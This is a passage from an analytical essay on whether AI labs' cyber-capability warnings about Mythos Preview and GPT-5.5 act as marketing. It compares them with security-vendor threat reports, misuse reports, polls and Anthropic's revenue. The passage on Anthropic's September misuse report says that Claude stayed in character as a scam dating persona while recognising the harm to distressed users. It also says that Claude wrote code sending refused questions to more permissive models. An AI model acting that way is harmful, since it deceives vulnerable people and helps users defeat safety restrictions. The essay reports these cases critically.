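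So far, the study shows that the companies found many flaws that attackers were not using. Some of those flaws might have become dangerous later, but six months of data cannot show how many attacks the program prevented.

The Chinese comparison group has several weaknesses. The firms are much smaller, averaging less than one disclosed flaw a month before the launch, compared with 29 at the firms with access. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If China had secretly tightened those rules in April, Project Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was, but Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms disclosed more flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in their products.

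The difference in size could also exaggerate the effect of access, because Mosk adds one to each monthly count before taking its logarithm, to include months with no flaws. A rise from 29 flaws to 58 then appears as 97% growth, while a rise from one to two appears as only 50%, although both counts have doubled. But Mosk also ran a version with the plain counts, and it gave an even larger estimate, so the added one does not explain his result.

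Exploitation is harder to compare. Investigators typically discover attacks on Chinese products 175 days after a flaw becomes public, but discover attacks on products from the firms with access on the day of publication. In the period Mosk used, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of disclosure, against 59 in products from the firms with access, so a few more or fewer Chinese cases could change the comparison considerably.

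As a check, Mosk compared the firms with 26 large companies outside China, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, and found an increase of only about 40%. This comparison had to stop in May, before the program expanded, and the effect in those first two months was smaller against the Chinese firms too. Anthropic never named the 40 or so additional organizations that got access in April. If some of the 26 were among them, Mosk was partly comparing users with other users, which would make the effect look too small.

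Neither comparison separates the effect of the model from the effect of the funding. The partners received free credits and took part in a highly publicized effort to find flaws, so they might have found many more with Opus 4.6 if someone had paid for an equally large search. Mosk's estimate is for joining Project Glasswing, so it is good evidence that the program produced real results but weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have produced them.

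Public records also cover only part of the work. Anthropic wrote in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the hard part was now checking and fixing them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Most of the flaws Anthropic claimed were therefore still not public, though for a reason that responsible security researchers would accept.

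### OpenAI restricts its own cyber model

OpenAI's Altman, who has complained of fear-based marketing, reacted badly to Anthropic's claims about Mythos, according to Neowin. Yet OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement when it released GPT-5.5 on April 23, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. It limited high-risk cyber uses in the public version and offered a less restricted version only to security professionals it had vetted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* lists a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber, along with Mythos Preview, among the strongest performers in AISI's simulated attack.

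OpenAI may have seen how much attention Anthropic received and wanted some too. Restricting a model suggests that the company has something worth restricting, and a developer without a model reserved for trusted experts may look second-rate beside a rival that has one. Altman's complaint doesn't rule out this motive, since a company can resent a rival's advertising and still copy it.

But OpenAI and Anthropic also faced a similar risk. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested. OpenAI had promised safeguards for models with High cyber capability in its *Preparedness Framework* a year before Mythos became publicly known. With similar models and policies, the two companies would probably have adopted similar restrictions even if neither had cared about publicity.

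Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, while OpenAI sold a general model to the public and limited one set of skills. OpenAI's approach is less dramatic, and it lets a company keep earning money from customers who have no interest in hacking. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June with Fable 5, and OpenAI later reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for selected users. This arrangement creates the least mystique, so the companies would have had little reason to settle on it if they had mainly wanted the appeal of a forbidden model.

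Companies can also copy a precaution for reasons unrelated to sales. Once Anthropic had publicly described such skills as dangerous, a competitor that offered them to everyone would have looked reckless after the first serious attack. In that case, Anthropic's publicity would have made the whole industry more careful, which quiet partnerships might not have done.

GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that fears about Mythos Preview were exaggerated, though some skeptics argue that OpenAI released a comparable model and no catastrophe followed. GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview on CAISI's test, and Epoch AI found that some comparisons that made the two look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. The public also never had unrestricted access to GPT-5.5's cyber skills, so its release cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic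 had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

A better test of the marketing explanation would be a case where a company restricts a model that outsiders then find ordinary. The company would have gained a reputation for a capability its model lacked, and shared risk could not explain the restriction. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 is such a case. GPT-2 comes closer, since two graduates could build a copy within months, but it was still one of the best text generators of its day.

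## Threat reports by security vendors and misuse reports by AI developers

Security companies, known as "vendors", were publishing alarming research about hackers, and selling protection from them, years before AI developers had a model to withhold. A vendor's threat report is a free document that describes a group of hackers, their victims and their methods. Since 2024, AI developers have published misuse reports, which give similar accounts of criminals and governments that used their models. Researchers have studied the vendors' reports for longer, and their work shows how a company can mislead the public with research that is mostly accurate.

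### How free research sells security

Threat-intelligence vendors make their money by selling private reports to subscribers and custom protection to individual clients. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue in *A tale of two cybers* that the vendors' free reports are mainly advertising for these paid services.

Security is hard to advertise because a year without a break-in may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody attacked. A detailed account of a foreign spy agency's tools gives buyers other evidence of a vendor's skill. Buyers may reason that staff who can analyze those tools can also deal with ordinary criminals. Reporters cover the story because it has a villain, and companies that fear the same hackers learn which vendor to call. Because buyers admire the company that caught the hackers, a vendor has a reason to make the hackers sound as formidable as possible.

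People in the industry have been fairly open about using threat reports as marketing. Maschmeyer and his co-authors quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, who wrote in 2015 that the intended purpose was "a PR-coup" to attract subscribers and win the industry's respect. They also cite JD Work, who judged that most public reports were "marketing collateral", aimed partly at market analysts and investors.

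### Mandiant and APT1

The best-known threat report came from Mandiant, an American company that investigated computer break-ins. On February 19, 2013, it accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing secrets from 141 victims since 2006. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the findings. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time.

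Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, the technical traces that hackers leave behind. The appendices of Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) cover the group's malicious software, internet domains, file fingerprints and encryption certificates. Any company could search its own network for these traces without paying Mandiant. But according to a passage reproduced on the blog Carolina Naturally (2013), Mandiant told readers that the indicators worked with its "free tools" and "commercial products", so the release also advertised products that Mandiant sold.

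Mandiant's report came out a week before RSA, the industry's big annual conference. Virus Bulletin (2013) pointed out the next day that this would have been a good time to seek publicity, but thought the report far too detailed to dismiss as a PR exercise. Rich (2013), in *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open*, recalled that people had criticized Mandiant for accusing China without showing its evidence, and wrote that nobody had ever released this much detail about such hackers. In a passage quoted in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*, the company said that three years earlier it had seen "no way to determine the extent" of the Chinese government's involvement, but that hundreds of investigations had changed its mind.

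Researchers with no stake in Mandiant's sales could build on its evidence. Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists, found that a malicious program called GLASSES shared much of its code, and a working control server, with a program that Mandiant had attributed to APT1.

Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, appeared on the cover of Fortune, and Mangalindan (2014), in *Kevin Mandia*, wrote there that the report had made him a national figure. On January 2, 2014, less than eleven months after the report, the security company FireEye announced that it had bought Mandiant for about $1 billion.

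The details of the sale make it hard to tell how much the report was worth. According to SecurityWeek, FireEye paid with 21.5 million shares and $106.5 million in cash. Its shares had closed at $41.13 that day, so the package was worth about $990 million, nearly nine-tenths of it in stock. FireEye had gone public three months earlier and investors valued it at almost $7 billion, as NSS Labs (2014) noted, so it could buy a large company without spending much cash. According to the Associated Press' *FireEye buys firm that tied cyberattacks to China* (2014), the shares jumped 22% after the announcement, which would have made the package worth almost $1.2 billion. FireEye had raised its revenue forecast at the same time, so investors may have been reacting to that as well.

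FireEye's chief executive, Dave DeWalt, gave a different reason for buying Mandiant. In *FireEye Makes Billion Dollar Bid for Mandiant* (Kerner, 2014), he said that Mandiant was often the first company people called after a serious breach, which would increase "the pull for our products". Mandiant had built that business before 2013. *Talking with Kevin Mandia, whose cyber-security company was just bought* (Primack, 2014) reported that investors had put $70 million into the company more than two years before the sale.

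Journalists writing about Mandiant's sale a year after its APT1 report still introduced the company by that report, which is good evidence that a threat report can make a company famous. It doesn't show how much the fame added to the price, because a company skilled enough to trace APT1 would have been worth buying even if it had shown its findings only to clients. Separating the effect of the fame from that of the skill would require knowing how many new clients approached Mandiant before and after February 2013, and how similar companies without a famous report did over the same period.

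### Which attacks go unreported

A vendor can mislead the public by choosing which attacks to write about, even if it exaggerates nothing. Maschmeyer and his co-authors expected vendors to prefer to report attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious culprit. Attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and nonprofit groups) often have none of these, and the victims can rarely afford to become customers.

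To test this, the researchers collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centers. Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13%, discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 had one as their main subject. Eight covered commercial spyware used against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

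These percentages alone don't prove that vendors neglect civil society, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target it. The researchers had better evidence about APT28, a group of hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. When the vendor SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36% belonged to civil society. Citizen Lab found 21% in another campaign. Yet of 57 vendor reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society. In a report on a different group, the vendor Trend Micro included a domain that imitated a Tibetan news site in its list of technical indicators, but named only government, healthcare, transport and technology targets in the text.

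Vendors also tended to blame governments that their mostly American customers already feared. They attributed 35 of 40 campaigns against civil society to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centers attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates.

Another possible reason, besides marketing, is that a vendor learns about attacks largely by watching its customers' networks, so it may never see an attack on a small charity. That would still be a commercial bias, but it wouldn't come from choosing what to publicize. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause. One of them, Ronald Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which produced the investigations behind all three of their case studies and has its own preference for civil society. Responding to the findings in Cybersecurity Dive, Zeltser said that if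 society considers the vendors' coverage insufficient, it should look to government organizations to fill the gap.

Paying customers may also get less coverage than they expect. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared the lists of indicators that vendors sell and found very little overlap. If two vendors track the same hackers but mostly find different traces, each is probably seeing only a small part of what the hackers do. An excellent free report about one attack is therefore weak evidence that the paid service will detect the next one.

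Many estimates of the total cost of cybercrime rely on surveys in which a few large answers can determine the result (Florêncio and Herley, 2011). Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country with 50 million adults, so that each answer stands for 50,000 people. One person who claims to have lost £20,000 then adds £1 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true. Anderson and colleagues (2012) reexamined a widely doubted estimate that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, and looked at different kinds of crime separately instead of producing another total. A reader can check Mandiant's list of internet domains much more easily than an estimate of total cost.

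Despite their faults, vendors' reports have been a public good, since anyone can use them to defend a network. They have also helped to calm some fears. In 2010, when there was little public data on cyberattacks by governments, William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a dozen programmers could threaten the United States. Vendors then supplied most of the public evidence about Stuxnet, the first malicious software known to have caused physical damage. Jon Lindsay, who also co-wrote *A tale of two cybers*, used that evidence to argue that such sabotage was beyond lone hackers and ordinary criminals. If advertising is detailed enough, it can include the evidence needed to refute its own exaggerations.

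### What AI developers publish

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks of abusive users by October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A typical case study describes who the users seemed to be, what they asked the model to do, and how far they got before OpenAI banned them.

The February 2026 edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, fake legal services and covert political campaigns. For one campaign, OpenAI showed six posts from six X accounts whose text matched comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reprinted the posts. An outsider can look for the posts and judge whether the accounts were working together, but has to rely on OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT wrote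 the text.

Much of the misuse OpenAI describes is mundane. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI observed that criminals fitted AI into their existing routines and that a growing number used several companies' models. Evidence that scammers are equally willing to use a competitor's chatbot does little for OpenAI's reputation. The company does promote AI as a defense, however, calling it "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams" in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025).

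Google is an AI developer and a security vendor, and has owned Mandiant since 2022. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) appears below a link to "Get a Demo" of Google's threat-intelligence service. In the summary, Google cites two of its AI tools, Big Sleep for finding software flaws and CodeMender for fixing them, as proof that AI can help defenders.

The main news in that report was Google's belief that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw and turn it into an attack. Google based this on the style of the attack code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. Google said it had warned the maker of the affected software, but it named neither the maker nor the criminals, so outsiders could not examine the code. Its account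 of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to work out how to operate the victim's phone, is easier to check because the security company ESET had identified the program first.

Google has sometimes chosen a less alarming interpretation. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Three months later, the company said it had not yet seen government hackers or propagandists achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

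### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, is much longer and covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Its subjects include espionage, biology and "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The evidence that outsiders can check varies a lot between cases.

| Case | What Anthropic reported | What outsiders can check |
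|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies | More than 20 organizations targeted, some through hotel Wi-Fi | Microsoft had described the Wi-Fi technique in July |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts that Claude helped to write | All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project, provided the tip and confirmed who was involved |
| Fake news sites | About 70 sites with at least 8,913 articles, run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic named the agency |
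| Fake dating apps | More than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Names of apps, domains and a network address |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Network addresses and domains, but not the victims' names |
| Alibaba's alleged copying of Claude | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July | Almost nothing without records from Anthropic or Alibaba |

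Several of the reported incidents could serve as advertising for Anthropic's models. Anthropic described the distillation campaigns as aimed at Claude's "most valuable capabilities", and a competitor that goes to such lengths to copy a model presumably thinks highly of it. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. Engineers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reportedly gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because of its safeguards. They switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose protections they considered weaker.

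Anthropic also stressed that, apart from one distillation case, nobody in the report had misused Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. This is a weaker recommendation for the newer products than it sounds, because Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months covered and most people could not use Mythos. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse.

Other passages are hard to explain as advertising. Claude almost always played the dating personas. In a few conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, it recognized the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. In another case, Anthropic banned a service that was helping virus researchers get around its restrictions, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent more permissive models the questions Claude would have refused.

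Anthropic was also restrained about biology. It judged that its weaker models had given one bird-flu researcher mostly clerical help, and wrote that the biological cases were not evidence of imminent threats made worse by Claude. It found that most of the propaganda in the report had drawn little or no real audience. These sections suggest that Anthropic wanted to do more than make its model look powerful.

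The biology section nevertheless ends with a commercial conclusion. Anthropic argues that because filters cannot tell what a specialist intends, the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for users it has vetted. It already sold cyber capabilities this way, starting with Project Glasswing. The argument may well be right, but security vendors' reports also present the threat first and the seller's remedy second.

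WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning a share offering that autumn. The timing is weak evidence that the offering prompted the report, because Anthropic had already published such reports in March, August and November 2025.

### Reporting on one's own product

When Mandiant exposed APT1, it described an attack that other people had carried out with tools Mandiant hadn't made. An AI developer describes the abuse of its own product, so a successful attack also means that its safeguards failed. This should discourage the developer from inventing or inflating attacks. But once it has decided to report one, it can gain by exaggerating how much the model contributed and how quickly its staff noticed.

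A security vendor looks good when it catches an expert, but an AI model looks powerful when it turns an amateur into a threat. One of Anthropic's headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop opened its article with the same idea. The article also mentioned an "exploit foundry" (an automated operation for developing attacks) run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's own, less startling account says it had identified two of the operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Students like these may have needed much less help from Claude than the word "undergraduates" suggests.

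Technical indicators are the best feature of Mandiant's report, but they only partly solve this problem. A list of network addresses lets a company check whether the same hackers attacked it, and lets other investigators connect the addresses to attacks they have seen. But it can't show whether Claude planned the attack or only corrected the spelling in an email. That evidence is in the conversation logs, which the developer keeps private, partly because they contain victims' stolen data. Even detailed accounts can therefore leave specialists unconvinced, as when critics disputed the evidence in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

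Victim counts have a similar limit, because they measure the harm and not the model's share of it. Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift by asking how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without. But it mostly supports its claims by judging that a campaign would once have needed a team of skilled people. It could sometimes gather stronger evidence. The criminals in the report include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for several earlier large data thefts. As Mosk did with disclosed flaws, investigators could compare the growth in such a group's monthly victim count after it started using Claude with the growth for groups that apparently didn't use AI.

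Of the security vendors' practices, outside confirmation would carry over best to AI developers' reports. Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks makes it much more likely that they took place, although it doesn't settle what Claude did in them. To address that question, a developer could let an independent body such as Britain's AI Security Institute read a sample of the logs in confidence and publish its own estimate of the model's contribution. The developer should not choose the sample, or the institute would be checking only the cases the company wanted publicized.

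Selection is a problem in misuse reports too. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A separate Anthropic study is a better guide to typical misuse because it covers 832 accounts the company banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, though it still leaves out people Anthropic never caught.

Maschmeyer and his co-authors could show what vendors left out because Citizen Lab and others had independently investigated some of the same hackers. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can search the companies' logs for cases they decided not to publish. When criminals download a free model and run it on their own computers, no developer has logs of what they do, so misuse reports will tend to overrepresent commercial models from the companies that write the reports.

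## How the press, the public and customers respond

Few people read system cards or misuse reports. Most hear about a dangerous capability from a news story and react as citizens, chatbot users or corporate buyers. In the year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Americans became more hostile to AI but also used it more. Anthropic's revenue grew almost as fast in the quarter before the announcement as in the quarter after it.

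### What is left by the time a warning reaches the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news articles from several countries by the kind of AI risk they covered. For most kinds of risk, but not privacy and security, the share of articles differed between countries by more than chance would explain. Readers' ideas of what is dangerous about AI therefore depend partly on where they live. But counting topics doesn't show whether reporters repeated a developer's caveats, which would require comparing the articles with the documents they reported on.

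A few articles on Mythos Preview left out important details. Anthropic's count of more than ten thousand serious flaws, for example, included its partners' discoveries, and many of the flaws still needed checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported in June that the model had "discovered more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems". This description omits the partners and the need for checking, and it places all the flaws in operating systems, although Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects of many kinds.

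A month after the announcement, Fast Company called Mythos a "cybersecurity tool" that Anthropic had restricted because it was "just too powerful for wider release". Mythos Preview was a general model that was also very good at hacking. By then Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own results and warned that nobody was defending the network the model had attacked, but the article mentions neither.

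The coverage also included skeptics, but many of them doubted Anthropic's motives more than its claims. Fast Company's skeptic was Altman, who sells a competing model and complained of "fear-based marketing". Readers who agree with him may think less of Anthropic, but they learn nothing from his complaint about whether the model can break into a computer. Khlaaf's objection in Mashable, that Anthropic had given no error rate, was more useful because readers learned what evidence was missing.

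These few articles can't show how common such omissions were. A researcher could list the main qualifications in Anthropic's and the institute's documents and count how many articles repeated each one in the first day, week and month. The researcher could also record when each outlet first quoted a security expert with no stake in the product.

### A public that dislikes AI and uses it

More American voters disliked AI than liked it even before the announcement of Mythos Preview. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, five weeks before the announcement. It found that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. Only 26% had positive feelings about AI, while 46% had negative ones. AI was slightly less popular than the immigration enforcement agency ICE and slightly more popular than the Democratic Party. Yet 56%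 of the voters had used ChatGPT or a similar product in the previous two or three months.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March and repeated some questions from April 2025. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55%. Even so, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same 11 months, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%.

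In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who follow AI closely seem to have stronger feelings in both directions, especially negative ones. This doesn't show that warnings caused those feelings, because people who follow AI also tend to be younger.

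Better evidence on Mythos Preview comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of about 1,300 adults before the announcement and about 1,300 after it. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both rounds.

| Share of US adults in the Annenberg survey | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a negative impact on the country | 42% | 39% |
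| Have heard, read or seen a great deal about AI | 27% | 23% |
| Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 16% | 21% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |

The warning doesn't seem to have frightened the general public, since the changes in expected harm and in support for regulation were small enough to be chance. It doesn't seem to have made people curious about AI either, since daily use fell. That drop was probably too large to be chance. The timing of the second round may explain some of it, because students have less use for a chatbot in summer, but daily use also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over.

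A lot of other AI news appeared in those four months, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of one announcement. A large effect in either direction would have shown up unless something else had canceled it out. It is more likely that a restricted model for security teams made little impression on most households.

Pew Research Center has asked a similar question every year since 2021, and its results also give little sign that the last three years of warnings, many of them about specific models, changed the public's overall view. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. ChatGPT became popular and company leaders began to talk about extinction at about the time of the rise, so either could have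 caused it.

Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Their growing concern may have much more to do with finding work than with hackers or biological weapons.

Party loyalty also affects how the public responds. In a survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans but only 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, although both groups had been exposed to much the same warnings.

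### Believing in the danger

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll from the autumn of 2026. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction.

Most of the public now believes that AI can do what the cybersecurity findings describe, which supports one part of the effect version of the advertising argument. But the findings may not have convinced them, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a real break-in is at least as persuasive as a test result.

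In the same poll, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, which is much less encouraging for anyone who hopes to sell AI this way. Many people evidently don't make the inference in Serazio's joke about office emails. They can believe that AI will break into a bank and still doubt that it will save them time. The questions used different words, "high risk" and "big chance", so the exact size of the gap means little.

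People can also hold an alarming belief without doing much about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

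Fear also doesn't always lead people to reject the technology. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried in September that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it completely. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Companies may find it somewhat reassuring that the public wants AI to continue, but people who want it to slow down are unlikely to welcome the next model.

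### Opposition to data centers

Hostility can harm AI companies more when it is directed at the data centers they need than when people only express it in opinion polls. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 percentage points in four months, with a margin of error of roughly five points. No other attitude the survey tracked changed nearly as much.

People probably turned against data centers for reasons other than Anthropic's warning, despite the timing, because their expectations of harm from AI did not rise over those months. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a data center in their community cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the pollsters offered only those three reasons, so opponents who feared AI itself could not say so.

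The Annenberg results are another hint that this is largely a separate issue. In June and July, 60% of frequent AI users opposed a local data center, close to the 64% among people who had not used AI in the past month.

Comparing different polls would exaggerate or hide the trend. In March, Quinnipiac found 65% opposition to the construction and Annenberg found 49%. They differed mainly because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed it, and 30% did. Roser makes the same point about polls on AI in general, saying that many people choose a middle answer if there is one.

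By November the issue had reached national politics. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* said that AI had brought doomsday warnings and had "arguably" helped Democrats who were skeptical of data centers win the midterm elections. The article gave no evidence that the warnings had influenced voters, and higher electricity bills could have produced the same result on their own.

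### Do warnings damage the brand?

Fast Company argues that AI companies are harming themselves by describing a new way for AI to ruin people's lives at every launch, though it acknowledges that they shouldn't hide their products' risks. It says successful technology brands "led with wonder, not worry", and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs introducing the iPhone by dwelling on the possibility that it would destroy attention spans. In its view, the public hears about enormous dangers but rather trivial benefits. At about the time of the Mythos warning, for example, the article's writer received an email from ChatGPT offering to help reschedule a meeting.

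The contrast describes how the industry talks well, and it fits the poll in which twice as many people believed AI could do the hacking as believed it could do the easier tasks. But the evidence that warnings caused the hostility is weak. Fast Company leads with the Mythos announcement and supports its case with the NBC poll, which was taken before the announcement. The article also mentions older warnings that could have influenced the poll, including one in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. But it then lists other things people associate with AI, such as job losses, cheating, bad advice and high energy use, and people could worry about those without a system card.

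These polls also cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show how a warning affected the company that gave it. A reader of the Mythos story might dislike AI more and still think Anthropic has the best model. The whole industry would then share the damage, as with the political harm from a warning, while the company kept most of the benefit. To measure the effect on individual companies, pollsters would have to ask about Anthropic and OpenAI by name, before and after a warning.

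The damage would also differ between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI loses a potential customer when a household refuses to use AI, but the refusal may matter very little to Anthropic.

### Organizations that wanted Mythos Preview

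In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, which is the clearest sign that customers wanted the restricted model. But Anthropic decided how many to admit, so it is hard to judge demand from that number. The number of organizations that applied and the number Anthropic turned away would be more informative.

Mythos Preview's high list price is also difficult to interpret as evidence that customers value the model, because participants started with free credits and accepting a free trial shows only curiosity. Paying after the credits run out would show that an organization values the model, most likely because it found flaws in the organization's software. By then the organization no longer has to rely on Anthropic's description.

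The warning may matter more to organizations that cannot get access to the model. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for public relations professionals, argues that buyers who can't test a product look for substitutes, such as who has been allowed to use it and who is worried about it. It also argues that restricting Mythos made Anthropic look both advanced and responsible to businesses, banks and investors. This is plausible, but the article gives no sales figures to support it. The article adds that a company that restricts access has to maintain that control, so reports of unauthorized access to Mythos immediately tested Anthropic's credibility.

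According to PRmoment, the European Union was reportedly in talks with Anthropic over concern about how such a model could affect banks and critical infrastructure. Attention from officials can lead to new rules as easily as to sales. But the same concern might make a bank want to buy the model, because if attackers will soon have a similar tool, the bank needs to find its own flaws first.

A warning can create demand, much as news of burglaries increases sales of locks. A bank that buys from Anthropic for this reason need not be impressed by the company or infer anything about how well Claude writes reports. If the threat is real, the bank is responding sensibly. The sale would still support the incentive version of the advertising argument, which requires only that the company gain.

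### Anthropic's revenue before and after the warning

Anthropic's sales are the most tempting evidence that findings of dangerous capabilities attract customers. The company often reports a run rate, which is its current pace of sales projected over a full year. The figures below come from Newsmax for October, the newsletter Augment Pulse for February, Fortune (2026) for May and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* for July.

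| Date | Run rate | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nearly $7 billion | Six months before the Mythos announcement |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Two months before |
| April 6, 2026 | Over $30 billion | The day before |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | The public could buy Fable 5 |

The first three rows show that Anthropic's run rate had already more than quadrupled in the six months before the announcement. This makes the warning a much less convincing explanation for the more than twofold rise in the last three rows. In October 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic target for 2026 was $26 billion, and it passed that figure before it had officially mentioned Mythos. The leak in late March came too late to explain much of the growth before the announcement.

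Quarterly revenue supports a similar conclusion. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish report based on CNBC's, gives growth of 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. Growth was slightly faster in the second quarter than in the first, but the first quarter ended a week before the announcement, so a good part of the increase came before it.

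A run rate of $30 billion is $2.5 billion a month. If sales had stayed at that level from April to June, Anthropic would have taken in $7.5 billion, compared with about $4.8 billion in the first quarter. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. So about 40% of the increase from the first quarter would have happened even if monthly sales had not grown after the announcement. This is a rough estimate, because revenue may be counted differently in a run rate than in a company's accounts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned investors about that difference.

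The other 60% came after the warning, but the warning didn't necessarily cause it. So few organizations could use Mythos Preview that most of the new revenue must have come from Anthropic's other models. The warning could have produced that revenue only if companies bought an ordinary Opus model because Mythos had impressed them.

There are several possible explanations for Anthropic's growth besides the warning. The Next Web attributed the growth to demand for Claude's coding abilities and, "more recently", to Mythos, without saying how much each contributed. Anthropic also released better versions of Opus during the same months. Its computing capacity was growing too, which could make the warning's effect look larger or smaller than it was. If Anthropic had more orders than its chips could handle, revenue would rise whenever new chips arrived, even without a warning. Any extra demand from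 the warning would lengthen the queue instead of raising revenue.

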